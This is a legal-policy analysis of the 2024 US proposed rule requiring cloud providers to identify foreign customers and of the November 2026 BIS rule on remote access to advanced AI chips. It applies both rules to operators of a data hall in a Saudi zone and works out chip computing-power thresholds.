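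The interim terms for using an account make sense for existing customers and for owners who join later. For new applicants, they conflict with the requirement that the provider verify customers before opening an account. The Department had evidently not settled this point, because it asked whether providers should be able to grant access before verification succeeds. An attacker needs a server for only a short time, so even a few days of access could defeat the purpose of verification.

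The proposal sets no limit on how long an account can stay unverified. Each provider would choose its own deadline for closing such an account and would have to disclose that deadline to the Department.

### Keeping, protecting and updating the records

The provider's record of each foreign customer and beneficial owner must contain:

- all the identifying information it obtained
- a copy or description of any document it relied on
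- the other methods it used, with their results
- how it resolved any substantive discrepancy

The provider must keep these records for at least two years after the account is closed or last accessed. The Department chose two years to give investigators time to obtain the file once they suspect an account. American banks must keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. Two years seems short, since a victim may discover a cyberattack late, but a longer period would leave more passport copies and home addresses for a thief to steal. The Department also asked what should happen when a foreign customer returns to an account after more than two years, by which time the provider may have deleted the file.

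The provider must protect the records by encryption or other means and let only employees with a need to know see them. It may share them with third parties only if doing so is lawful or consistent with the rule. It may exchange threat information and good security practices with other American providers.

Ownership can change after the account opens, so the program must require customers to tell the provider when they add a beneficial owner. The provider must also re-check customers' information at intervals it sets according to risk. These checks are more important than the notice because a customer that has sold itself to a hostile buyer has little reason to report the sale.

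### Reporting to the Commerce Department

The provider would certify its program to the Department when it first puts the program in place, and again within a year of each previous certification. It could file each yearly certification up to 60 calendar days early. A newly established provider would have to certify before giving any foreign customer an account. Between certifications, a provider would have to give separate notice of any significant change in its business or material change to its program.

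On the form, the provider describes its verification tools, its methods for detecting attacks, its services and customers abroad, and its foreign resellers, whose programs it is also responsible for. It states how many customers it has and how many foreign customers it has not verified. For each unverified customer, it gives the date it provided the account, the steps and timetable for verification, the date it will close the account if those steps fail, and how it will stop the customer from opening another. In the yearly version, it also confirms that it has reviewed its program, updated it for new services and threats, and recorded the outcome of each failed verification.

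The Department did not propose to approve programs in advance, though it asked whether it should. It could demand a provider's written program, which the provider would have to deliver within ten calendar days. The provider would then have to fix any shortcomings the Department found, within a reasonable time set by the Department. The Department could also assess a provider's compliance yearly or whenever the risk seemed to justify it, and request an audit.

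The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a large rental of AI chips, the second figure could be much higher. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A provider facing a civil penalty would have 30 calendar days to contest it in writing, and the Secretary of Commerce would have another 30 to decide.

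### Reports on foreign AI training

The part of the proposal that came from Executive Order 14110 would have required a provider to report within 15 calendar days if it knew, or had good reason to believe, that a foreign person's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would have had the same 15 days to report to its American provider, which would have passed the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Follow-up answers and corrections would also have been due within 15 days. Each report would have identified the customer and its owners and given the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the chips used, the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and any theft of weights or similar serious incident in the previous four years. The proposal set no computing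 threshold. The Department intended to publish the technical conditions separately and revise them as the technology changed.

### The exemption for an abuse-deterrence program

A provider could avoid the whole identification procedure by persuading the Secretary of Commerce that it had another good way to prevent abuse, called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would list "red flags", such as suspicious identity papers, unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim, then watch for them, respond when they appear, and keep the list up to date. Responses would range from contacting the customer to closing the account and notifying the police. The board of directors, a board committee or a senior manager would have to approve the program and help oversee it.

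A provider would apply for an exemption in writing. Before deciding, the Secretary would consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. They would consider whether the program fits the provider's size, how well it would deter and detect abuse, and whether the provider supervises its resellers. Voluntarily helping investigators would count in the provider's favour, as would belonging to an industry consortium that pools data on attacks without exposing customers' private information. The proposal sets no deadline for the decision. An exempt provider would report on its program yearly, and the Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time. The Secretary could also exempt a single reseller, a type of account or a type of customer. No exemption would remove the duty to report AI training.

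The exemption in effect replaces a check on who the customer is with a check on how it behaves. This may work well against cyberattacks, since an attack produces traffic that a skilled provider can notice even if the customer signed up with a forged passport. But an exempt provider need not keep the identity records that investigators originally wanted. The exemption would also be a poor fit for chip control, because a tenant with a barred parent company may use its rented chips normally and give no warning sign.

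Large providers would probably benefit most from exemptions, because they already have security teams doing this work. If they all obtained exemptions, the identification procedure would apply mainly to smaller companies.

### Special measures against a country or a person

Identification applies to one customer at a time, while the special measures would let the Secretary prohibit whole groups of accounts or set conditions on them.

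The Secretary could use one measure against a country if a significant number of foreign persons there offered American IaaS that attackers used, or obtained it directly for attacks. The measure would apply to foreign persons located in that country, including innocent ones. The Secretary would consider the extent to which attacks come from the country, whether attackers have obtained American services there, and whether American investigators can get information from it, for instance under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The other measure targets a particular foreign person with a pattern of obtaining American services for attacks or supplying them to attackers. Before using it, the Secretary would also consider how much legitimate business the person does and whether a milder measure would be enough.

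In both cases the Secretary must consult the same security officials as for an exemption, and the Secretaries of State and the Treasury. They would weigh the likely harm to legitimate business, supply chains, investigations, foreign policy and the competitiveness of American providers. The Secretary would then publish a written determination and notify two congressional committees within ten calendar days.

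The proposal is inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. In the Department's explanation, a determination takes effect 30 days after publication. Under the regulation, the Secretary imposes the measure immediately, but no provider has to act on it for 180 calendar days. The regulation would prevail because the explanation is not binding. A measure lapses after 365 days unless the Secretary extends it, so a first measure would bind providers for only about 185 days. Because attackers would have six months' notice and can change servers in an afternoon, the measures look better suited to dealing with a reseller or country with a lasting problem than to stopping an attack in progress.

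### The objections and the Department's replies

The 21 replies of 2021 raised most of the main objections, and the Department answered them in the proposal.

Commenters disagreed about privacy law. Some wanted the process to respect the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy statute, and some worried about its effect on talks then under way on data flows between the United States and other countries. Many others thought privacy law already protected attackers too well. They wanted the police to regain access to domain-name registrars' records, which the GDPR had made harder to obtain. The proposal excludes registration services, so this last group got little of what it wanted.

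The Department replied that it had tried to respect national and international obligations, with the information either unprotected by the law or covered by an exemption. This reply is thin because the GDPR treats the names, home addresses and IP addresses of identifiable people as personal data, and the Department did not identify the exemption it had in mind. The GDPR does let a company process data to meet a legal duty, but only if the duty comes from EU or member-state law, so an American rule would not qualify. A provider covered by the GDPR would need another ground, perhaps its own legitimate interest in preventing abuse, and would have to justify each item it collected. This could become a practical problem in a data hall under German law.

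Some commenters predicted that the rule would fail because capable attackers would evade identity checks. The Department reported this view without answering it directly. The commenters are probably right about intelligence services and well-funded criminals, who can buy a stolen identity or pay somebody to front a company. Less capable attackers would find evasion harder. The checks also make it harder to switch servers every few days, the tactic that prompted the executive order, because each switch may require a new identity. Somebody using a false identity can also leave real traces in payment details and login records.

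Commenters also worried that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers with headquarters outside the United States, and some doubted that the measures would work at all. The Department said that it had studied the Treasury's sanctions procedures and tried to keep costs down, and it made competitive harm one of the factors the Secretary must weigh. That is a fair answer to the concern about special measures, but it does not address a customer who dislikes handing over its owners' details and can rent similar servers elsewhere without doing so.

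Most commenters expected substantial compliance costs. The Department accepted that some providers would face such costs and adopted the flexible, risk-based approach that several commenters had requested. It also kept the exemption, although some commenters thought this went against the purpose of the executive order.

A second round of comments followed in spring 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged that identifying customers is meant to protect national security. American agencies normally answer such comments when they issue a final rule. No final rule has been issued, so the companies that commented in 2024 have had no formal reply.

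### What has become of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the presidential instructions behind the AI training reports and the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers. He left in place Executive Order 13984, which he had signed four years earlier. That order still supports the core of the proposal: the written program, the data on customers and owners, verification, records, the exemption and the special measures. The order depends on the emergency declared in 2015, which lapses unless the president renews it each year.

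The training reports would be hard to keep, because Executive Order 13984 covers identity, records and restrictions on accounts, and a report on a training run fits none of these well. The Department might be able to keep some of the reseller duties, since the order mentions sub-lessees and reselling was one of the reasons for issuing it. The proposal's formal list of legal authorities helps a little here, because it includes Executive Order 13984 and omits the revoked Executive Order 14110, so the Department never relied on the revoked order alone.

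There is no sign that the Department has finished or withdrawn the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes it as proposed but not yet enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists it as "processing consultation", the stage it reached when comments closed in April 2024.

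The government's published plans suggest that it is in no hurry to finish the customer-identification rule. The rule is missing from the highlights of the spring 2025 agenda in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The highlights include a rule on "Cloud Computing Products and Services", but it belongs to a separate series on the security of the technology supply chain. The federal agenda released in early July 2026 covers actions that agencies expect to take within twelve months, actions they have completed, and long-term actions they may be working on, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg listed short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules from the Commerce Department's entries, and the customer-identification rule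 is in none of the four lists.

That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the firm was selecting rules that affect international trade and may have left this one out. But the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* also omits the proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security's three priorities for the 2026 budget year, which are a new framework for AI chip exports, a process for copper tariffs, and looser controls on drones. The proposal is most likely dormant, meaning it is still open in law but no one is visibly working on it.

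The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the November 2026 chip rule as an extension of existing limits on shipping chips, under its own rulemaking number. That rule did not finalize the 2024 proposal.

The Department could still revive the 2024 text, since American law sets no general expiry date for proposed rules. It would have to drop or rework the parts that came from the revoked order, and it might need new public comments if the facts had changed too much. It would also have to renumber the sections, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved the surrounding regulations to another part of the federal code. The 2024 proposal planned to give providers up to a year to comply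 after publication of a final rule, so even a rule issued in December 2026 might not fully bind the American company until the end of 2027.

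## Applying the US proposal to operators inside a zone

Whether the American company outside Riyadh would have to put the Malaysian firm through this procedure depends on a few definitions, most of them from Executive Order 13984. Oddly, under these definitions the rule covers the company if it runs the hall through a branch, but mostly does not if it sets up a Saudi subsidiary to run the same hall.

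### The definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security put all the definitions in one section of the proposed regulation. Five of them decide the rule's reach.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| United States person | A US citizen or permanent resident; an "entity organized under the laws of the United States" or of a jurisdiction within it "(including foreign branches)"; or "any person located in the United States" |
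| Foreign person | "a person that is not a United States person" |
| US IaaS provider | "any United States person that offers any Infrastructure as a Service product" |
| US IaaS product | Any IaaS product that a US person owns, and any "operated within the territory of the United States" |
| Account | "a formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products to a person", with recorded transactions |

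The duty to run a customer identification program falls on each "U.S. IaaS provider of U.S. IaaS products", so it covers an operator only if the operator is a US person and sells a US product. Whether a company is a US person depends on where it was organised, not on who owns it. A large Saudi company would normally not be a US person even if all its shareholders were American, whereas an American citizen renting out a few servers from Riyadh would be.

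The location of the servers matters only to the second test, which American ownership alone can satisfy. A product can therefore count as American even if it runs entirely in Saudi Arabia.

The proposal is less clear about what it means to own an IaaS product, which it defines as "a product or service offered to a consumer". The owner might be the company that owns the servers, the one that owns the software dividing them among customers, or the one that sells the service, and in Riyadh these could be three different companies. In a related example in the proposal, an American company trains an AI model for a foreign customer on equipment in a third company's building. The American company has to report the training, so evidently it doesn't matter who owns the building. But the reporting duty applies to US providers whatever product they sell, so the example doesn't show who owns the product.

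The regulation mentions foreign branches, which belong to the same legal company, but not foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies. In the 2021 call for comments that led to the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, the Commerce Department asked how it should treat subsidiaries and how covering them would affect international commerce. The commenters who answered wanted subsidiaries left out. They argued that the executive order dealt with threats from US IaaS products, not from products offered by foreign subsidiaries, so covering subsidiaries would exceed the order.

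The Department agreed, and wrote in its explanation of the proposal that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider is not a US provider. The explanation is not binding, but the regulation leads to the same result, because a company organised under Saudi law is not organised under American law. The commenters' reasoning is weaker than their conclusion, because a subsidiary may well sell a US IaaS product if its parent owns the product.

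The regulation defines the product by whether a US person owns it or it is operated in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), a law firm's summary of the proposal, applies this test to the provider instead. On that reading, the rule would cover every American-owned subsidiary in Riyadh. The Department's explanation also contradicts this reading.

### Five operators in one hall

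Suppose that the hall, the chips and the Malaysian applicant stay the same and only the operator changes.

The easiest case is a branch of the American company, which is part of a US person and offers IaaS. If the company owns both the equipment and the service, the product is also a US IaaS product, so the company must identify the Malaysian firm just as it would in Virginia. The result is less certain if the branch rents chips owned by a Saudi company such as HUMAIN, because the American company could argue that it does not own the product. The Department's explanation does not settle this, since it treats US resellers as providers only when they resell US IaaS products. The better reading is probably that the product is the service the tenant buys, which belongs to the American company.

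If a Saudi-incorporated subsidiary runs the hall, the operator fails the first test. The Malaysian firm could still come under the rule in two ways. The first depends on who signs the contract, because the proposal defines a customer as someone who "contracts with an IaaS provider". If the firm signs with the American parent and the subsidiary only keeps the machines running, the parent has to identify the firm.

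Whether the proposal covers a US provider's subsidiary in the zone depends partly on where the subsidiary gets the capacity it sells. The proposal defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an IaaS account set up to supply IaaS to third parties. A subsidiary that buys capacity from its parent and sells it to tenants seems to fit, since an agreement within the group is a formal business relationship with recorded transactions. The parent would then have to make the subsidiary run a customer identification program. The Department excluded subsidiaries from the term "US IaaS provider", but it did not address whether they could be foreign resellers. Only a subsidiary that runs its own service on its own equipment and signs up its own tenants seems to fall outside the rule. Even then, a US office might make it a "person located in the United States", which the proposal does not define.

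A joint venture with a Saudi partner raises the same questions, and also whether the partners' shares matter. The proposal counts joint ventures as entities. It sets an ownership threshold for customers' beneficial owners but not for operators, so a venture organised in Riyadh is foreign and one organised in Delaware is American, even if the other country's partner holds 99 per cent. Where a joint venture is only a contract between two companies, the American partner is a US provider if it offers the service to tenants. The regulation is also unclear on whether a product half-owned by a US person counts as American-owned. The capacity that Amazon Web Services plans with HUMAIN could be inside or outside the rule, depending on how the two companies arrange it.

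The fourth operator is an independent Saudi company that resells an American provider's service. Because it is a foreign person, the Department cannot act against it directly under the proposal. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* explains that the rule would bind such a reseller only indirectly, by requiring its American supplier to ensure that it runs its own customer identification program. The Malaysian firm would go through much the same check as at the branch, if the reseller duties survive the revocation of the order they rest on.

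If the Saudi reseller buys from the American company's Saudi subsidiary, there may be no US provider in the chain. However, the proposal's reseller duties apply to US providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resellers to resell their products, and a parent that licenses its software to the subsidiary arguably enables the resale. The product must still be the parent's own, which again depends on what owning a product means.

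It is also unclear who counts as a reseller. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, complained that the proposal gives no guidance on when a company that adds its own functions to rented capacity stops being a reseller. A Saudi company that rented American servers and offered a payroll program on them should not count as one, because its customers could not install their own software. A company that offered AI chips with a set of ready-made tools would be harder to classify.

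The last operator is a Saudi company that sells its own service on American-made chips. It meets neither test, because it is Saudi and it owns and runs the product in Saudi Arabia. None of the definitions mentions where the hardware came from. The result is uncertain only if an American company does more than sell the chips, for example by signing tenants itself.

This case undercuts a prediction by Crowell & Moring that the proposal could close off China's remote access to restricted chips. A Chinese company that did not want to answer the branch's questions could rent the same model of chip from the Saudi company in the next hall. Even at the branch, the program would only establish who the customer was and would not by itself forbid the rental.

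### When the United States is the guest state

Now suppose that Saudi Arabia makes its agreement with the United States instead of Germany, so that American law applies inside the hall. The proposal, once final, would bind only US persons there, just as it would in Virginia. The Saudi subsidiary would still be foreign, so the proposal would not bind it.

The result would change if the hall counted as American territory. The product would then be American regardless of who owned it, and an operator with premises in the hall would arguably be a "person located in the United States". All five operators could be covered, including the Saudi company with its own service.

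That reading is unlikely to succeed. Saudi Arabia would be agreeing to let American law apply in the zone, but the land would remain Saudi territory. American law does not treat even American embassies as US soil for citizenship by birth. Courts have sometimes been more flexible about land under American control, depending on the statute's wording. In 1948 the US Supreme Court held that a base leased from Britain in Bermuda was a "possession" of the United States under a wage law. A year later it held that a similarly leased base in Newfoundland was in a "foreign country" under a law on claims against the government. The proposal refers to "territory", which is narrower than "possession", and the United States would have much less control over a Saudi data hall than it had over those bases.

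One definition, that of "foreign jurisdiction", does depend on jurisdiction, because it excludes places "subject to the civil or military jurisdiction of the United States". The hall might therefore be neither American territory nor a foreign jurisdiction. This would not affect customer identification, because the term matters only for the special measures, which let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts for people located in a particular country. But a tenant with an office inside the hall could argue that a measure against Saudi Arabia did not apply to it.

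Most tenants will have no office in the zone. A software company that rents servers there is a foreign person if it is a Saudi company located in Jeddah. Renting a server cannot count as being located where the server is. If it did, every foreign customer of a data centre in Virginia would be a US person, and providers would have no foreign customers to identify.

The Department raised a related question in 2021, before the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal. The executive order allowed it to restrict accounts opened or maintained "in the United States" for particular foreign persons, and the Department asked whether that phrase referred to the location of the customer or of the infrastructure. The proposed regulation omits the phrase from the measure, so a restriction on a named attacker could cover an account with the Riyadh branch.

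Treating the hall as American territory would bring more operators under the rule, but it would also exempt some customers from verification. A tenant with staff in the hall would become a US person, and its account would be exempt if all its beneficial owners were US persons too.

In a virtual hub, American law would cover only the content of customers domiciled or incorporated in the United States, and most of those incorporated there would be exempt from verification anyway.

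### When the guest state forbids disclosure

Suppose instead that German law applies in the hall and forbids giving customers' data to the American government. This ban would interfere little with the proposal, because the operator would send that government little information about individual customers. Its yearly certification would include some details of unverified accounts but not the names of ordinary customers. The provider keeps the customer files, and the proposal does not require it to store them in a particular country. The American company's branch could therefore check the Malaysian firm, store the file in Riyadh and certify its program without breaking the German ban.

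If American investigators wanted the file, the branch could have to break either American or EU law. One stated purpose of the records is "to facilitate law enforcement requests", but the proposal relies on existing powers for those requests. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored, if investigators use the proper legal process. Article 48 of the GDPR recognises a foreign order to disclose personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, though a company may have other grounds for a transfer. American courts can order disclosure despite a foreign ban, as the Supreme Court held in 1987 in a case involving a French law.

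The reports on AI training would have caused a more direct conflict, because they would have identified customers to the US government without any request from investigators. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, argued that the reports appeared to violate American law as well. The Stored Communications Act bars providers from giving subscriber records to the government without legal process such as a subpoena, unless an exception applies. This objection does not apply to the customer files, which the provider keeps but does not routinely send to the government.

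The proposal contains no exception for conflicts with foreign law. The Secretary could exempt a "specific type of Account", perhaps including accounts in a hall governed by German law, but only after finding that good security practices would deter abuse. A secrecy law could even count against the zone, because American investigators' access to information is one factor in deciding whether to restrict accounts from a country. The proposal does not address a case where the hall is in Saudi Arabia but the secrecy law is German, so Saudi Arabia might face restrictions over a rule that it had only allowed to apply there.

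### Whether to reach foreign subsidiaries

As written, the proposal would leave out a Saudi subsidiary with its own service, a joint venture organised in Saudi Arabia, the Saudi company selling its own service, and probably a reseller supplied by the subsidiary or the joint venture. A rule about American companies can hardly be expected to cover the Saudi company. Leaving out the subsidiary is harder to defend, because its American parent may own all of it, write its software and manage its accounts.

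The main argument for covering subsidiaries is that a company could otherwise avoid the rule by registering a subsidiary in Riyadh and moving its tenants' contracts there. In some zones, it would have to use a local company anyway. The Saudi draft requires the provider of a virtual hub to be a Saudi company, so no virtual-hub provider could be a US person by incorporation, even if its owners were American.

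The gap looks stranger when compared with the rules for resellers. An American provider would have to make sure that an independent Saudi reseller identified its customers, but would have no such duty for a wholly owned subsidiary selling its own service. The Department also refused to exempt small providers, because attackers could use even a small one to harm the whole network. A large subsidiary would be at least as useful to attackers.

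The strongest argument on the other side comes from the executive order, which includes foreign branches in its definition of a US person but does not mention subsidiaries. This suggests that the president meant to leave them out, and the Department cannot easily add them by regulation. The omission is a good reason not to call a subsidiary a US provider, but a weaker reason not to give the American parent a duty to supervise it.

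CCIA (2024), a trade association for communications and technology companies, objected more broadly that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize the Department to regulate dealings solely between US persons or the flow of information across borders. The first point has little force here, because a Saudi subsidiary renting servers to a Malaysian firm is not a dealing solely between US persons. The second would apply to a subsidiary as much as to its parent if a court accepted that renting out servers counts as transmitting information.

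Other governments might object to an American rule for companies organised under their laws. CCIA already worried that the proposal would require foreign resellers to collect data about customers using infrastructure outside the United States, and that other governments would copy it. Some might do so to identify dissidents and journalists. A rule for subsidiaries would set a wider precedent, which China could cite to make its own cloud companies' subsidiaries identify customers in Europe.

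According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded in 2023 that such identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse and could increase friction with key allies. For a similar reason, CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), from American, Japanese and German industry bodies, asked the Department to consider limiting the AI-training reports to customers from countries of concern. It did not propose the same limit for customer identification, where the limit would be circular in the same way as the Saudi virtual hub.

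On competition, BSA warned that customers might switch to foreign providers, which would not have to do the same checks, to avoid waiting for verification. This is a realistic worry in a Saudi zone, where a competitor could be running the same chips in the next hall. But an American company's branch would already face that disadvantage. Excluding subsidiaries would do less to remove it than to reward American companies for turning branches into subsidiaries.

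The cost of covering subsidiaries is hard to estimate. The Department expected a check to take about 20 minutes and cost $39 per new account, and estimated that the whole proposal would cost between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. Those figures are probably too high for most cloud accounts, because bank reviews usually go further than the proposal would require, but $39 looks low for a company with owners in several countries. The Department also left out the cost of foreign resellers' own programs because foreign companies would bear it. It could not reasonably do the same for subsidiaries, whose costs reduce their American parents' profits.

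The case for covering subsidiaries seems stronger, provided the duty falls on the parent. The subsidiary would remain a Saudi company under Saudi law, and the Department would enforce the rule against the parent, which is within its jurisdiction. Conflicts with Saudi or German privacy law would remain, so the rule would also need an exception, or at least a procedure, for cases where local law forbids a step in the identity check.

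### Changing the wording

The smallest useful change would be to extend the proposed clause on foreign resellers, so that each US provider must also ensure that foreign companies under its control run customer identification programs. American sanctions on Iran are a precedent. Since 2012 they have covered foreign companies that US persons own or control, and the American parent is liable for civil penalties. But Congress passed a statute for that purpose, and the reseller clause was based partly on a revoked order, so a new executive order would give the Department firmer legal authority.

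The rule could instead drop the test of the provider's nationality and bind anyone who sells a US IaaS product. This would cover a subsidiary only if the parent counted as the owner of the product. It would also bind independent Saudi resellers directly, but the Department would have trouble fining those with no assets in the United States.

If the United States were the guest state, the treaty could treat the hall as American territory for this rule alone. The drafters should apply this treatment only to operators and products, so that tenants with offices in the hall would not become US persons.

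The table compares these changes for the five operators, assuming that the subsidiary and joint venture are organised in Saudi Arabia, own their equipment, run their own services and sign up their own tenants, and that the reseller duties remain in the rule.

| Operator | As proposed | Parent must supervise companies it controls | Rule binds any seller of a US product | Treaty treats the hall as US territory |
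|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch of a US company | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Saudi subsidiary | Missed | Covered through the parent | Covered if the parent owns the product | Covered if located in the hall |
| Joint venture | Missed | Covered if the American partner controls it | Doubtful if the American partner owns only part of the product | Covered if located in the hall |
| Saudi reseller of a US provider's service | Covered through the US provider | Covered through the US provider | Covered directly | Covered through the US provider, and directly if located in the hall |
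| Saudi company with its own service on US-made chips | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered if located in the hall |

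## Checking tenants under the November 2026 US chip export rule

A Saudi company that sells its own cloud service on American-made chips would fall outside the 2024 proposal, but the 2026 chip rule has applied to it since 19 November. The rule covers the chips regardless of who owns or runs them. If the hall outside Riyadh has enough of them, its operator must find out whether the Malaysian firm or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo. Before November, it mostly did not matter under American export law who rented a chip.

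### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within one foreign country). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. When a customer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Riyadh, only data crosses the border.

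BIS considered what this meant for cloud companies in a series of advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes the main ones. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity is not the exporter when its customer exports the resulting data. In 2011 it added that the provider needs no export licences for foreign IT staff who can access customers' controlled data. In 2014 it concluded that letting customers run a program in the cloud without downloading it does not count as exporting the program.

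These letters dealt with particular facts, and BIS never meant them as complete rules for cloud computing, but companies built a business on them. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East sold time on advanced chips to customers in countries that could not import those chips without a licence.

This mattered more after October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of AI chips to China. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper by the think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent in 2026. BIS warned in May 2025 that providers could need a licence to rent out chips for AI training if they knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction,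 but few cloud companies know that much about a customer's work.

A company's ownership already affected whether it could buy chips. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. Some exporters doubted that the requirement still applied after May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Guidance from BIS (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applies wherever a subsidiary is located. A Chinese group's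 subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from an independent data centre in the same city.

### How section 744.24 reaches a rental

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added section 744.24 to the regulations. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. (The rule calls them "SI" chips, for "super intelligence", because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".)

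BIS treats rental to such a company as a use of the chip and restricts deliveries for that use, rather than declaring the rental itself an export. The restriction can also apply after delivery, because an in-country transfer includes a change of use. If the operator in Riyadh starts renting a large block of chips to a Chinese company, it has legally made a transfer even though the chips stay in their racks. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the old position considerably without overturning it entirely.

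The rule took effect as soon as BIS published it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 Act to skip the usual round of public comment. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could amend the rule in response.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This could be a problem for operators, who normally ask BIS staff what unclear wording means.

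### Which chips and which tenants

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes the test most fully. An operator would first check whether its hardware is covered. The rule applies to advanced AI chips (export category 3A090), computers that contain them (4A090), and related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Nearly all current chips for training large AI models fall into these categories, but ordinary web servers do not.

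The operator then checks where the tenant and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A firm incorporated in Kuala Lumpur comes under the rule if its head office is in Shenzhen, or if its head office is in Kuala Lumpur but its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shanghai. The founder's nationality is irrelevant, so a Malaysian company that a Chinese citizen owns and runs from Malaysia does not count as Chinese under the rule.

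The search for individual owners in the 2024 proposal could miss a tenant's parent company, but the parent is the one thing the operator must identify under the chip rule.

The rule also covers indirect access, and computing provided "to or for" such a company. Suppose the Malaysian firm has only Malaysian owners but rents the chips to train a model for a client in Beijing. The computing is arguably for the client, even though the client never logs in. An operator that checked only the account holder's name and owners would miss this.

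In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and investigators can infer that awareness when a company chooses to ignore facts it has or avoid learning more. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) reports that enforcement increasingly relies on this standard and on warning signs that companies ignored. An operator therefore gains little from not asking who owns a tenant, but one that investigated properly and was deceived by a good forgery has a defence.

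### Counting to 12 million

The rule applies only above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each value it processes. A chip can usually work at several bit lengths, and the highest result counts. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but TPP uses the "dense" speed, measured without skipping them.

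Nvidia lists the H100's dense 16-bit speed as about 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the limit of 12,000,000. Servers usually hold eight of these chips, so the limit is about 95 servers.

For the newer GB300, Nvidia publishes a dense speed of 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 60,000. Two hundred of these chips reach the threshold exactly, and one more would exceed it. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so a tenant would exceed the threshold with the third rack.

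| Nvidia chip | Dense speed used (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | about 333 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

The Malaysian firm wants several hundred chips, and the chip model determines whether that exceeds the threshold. Four hundred H100s have a combined TPP of about 6.3 million, roughly half the threshold, while 400 GB300s have 24 million, twice the threshold. The operator therefore can't tell its sales staff to investigate every tenant who wants more than a fixed number of chips. As chips get faster, more tenants will exceed the threshold unless BIS raises it.

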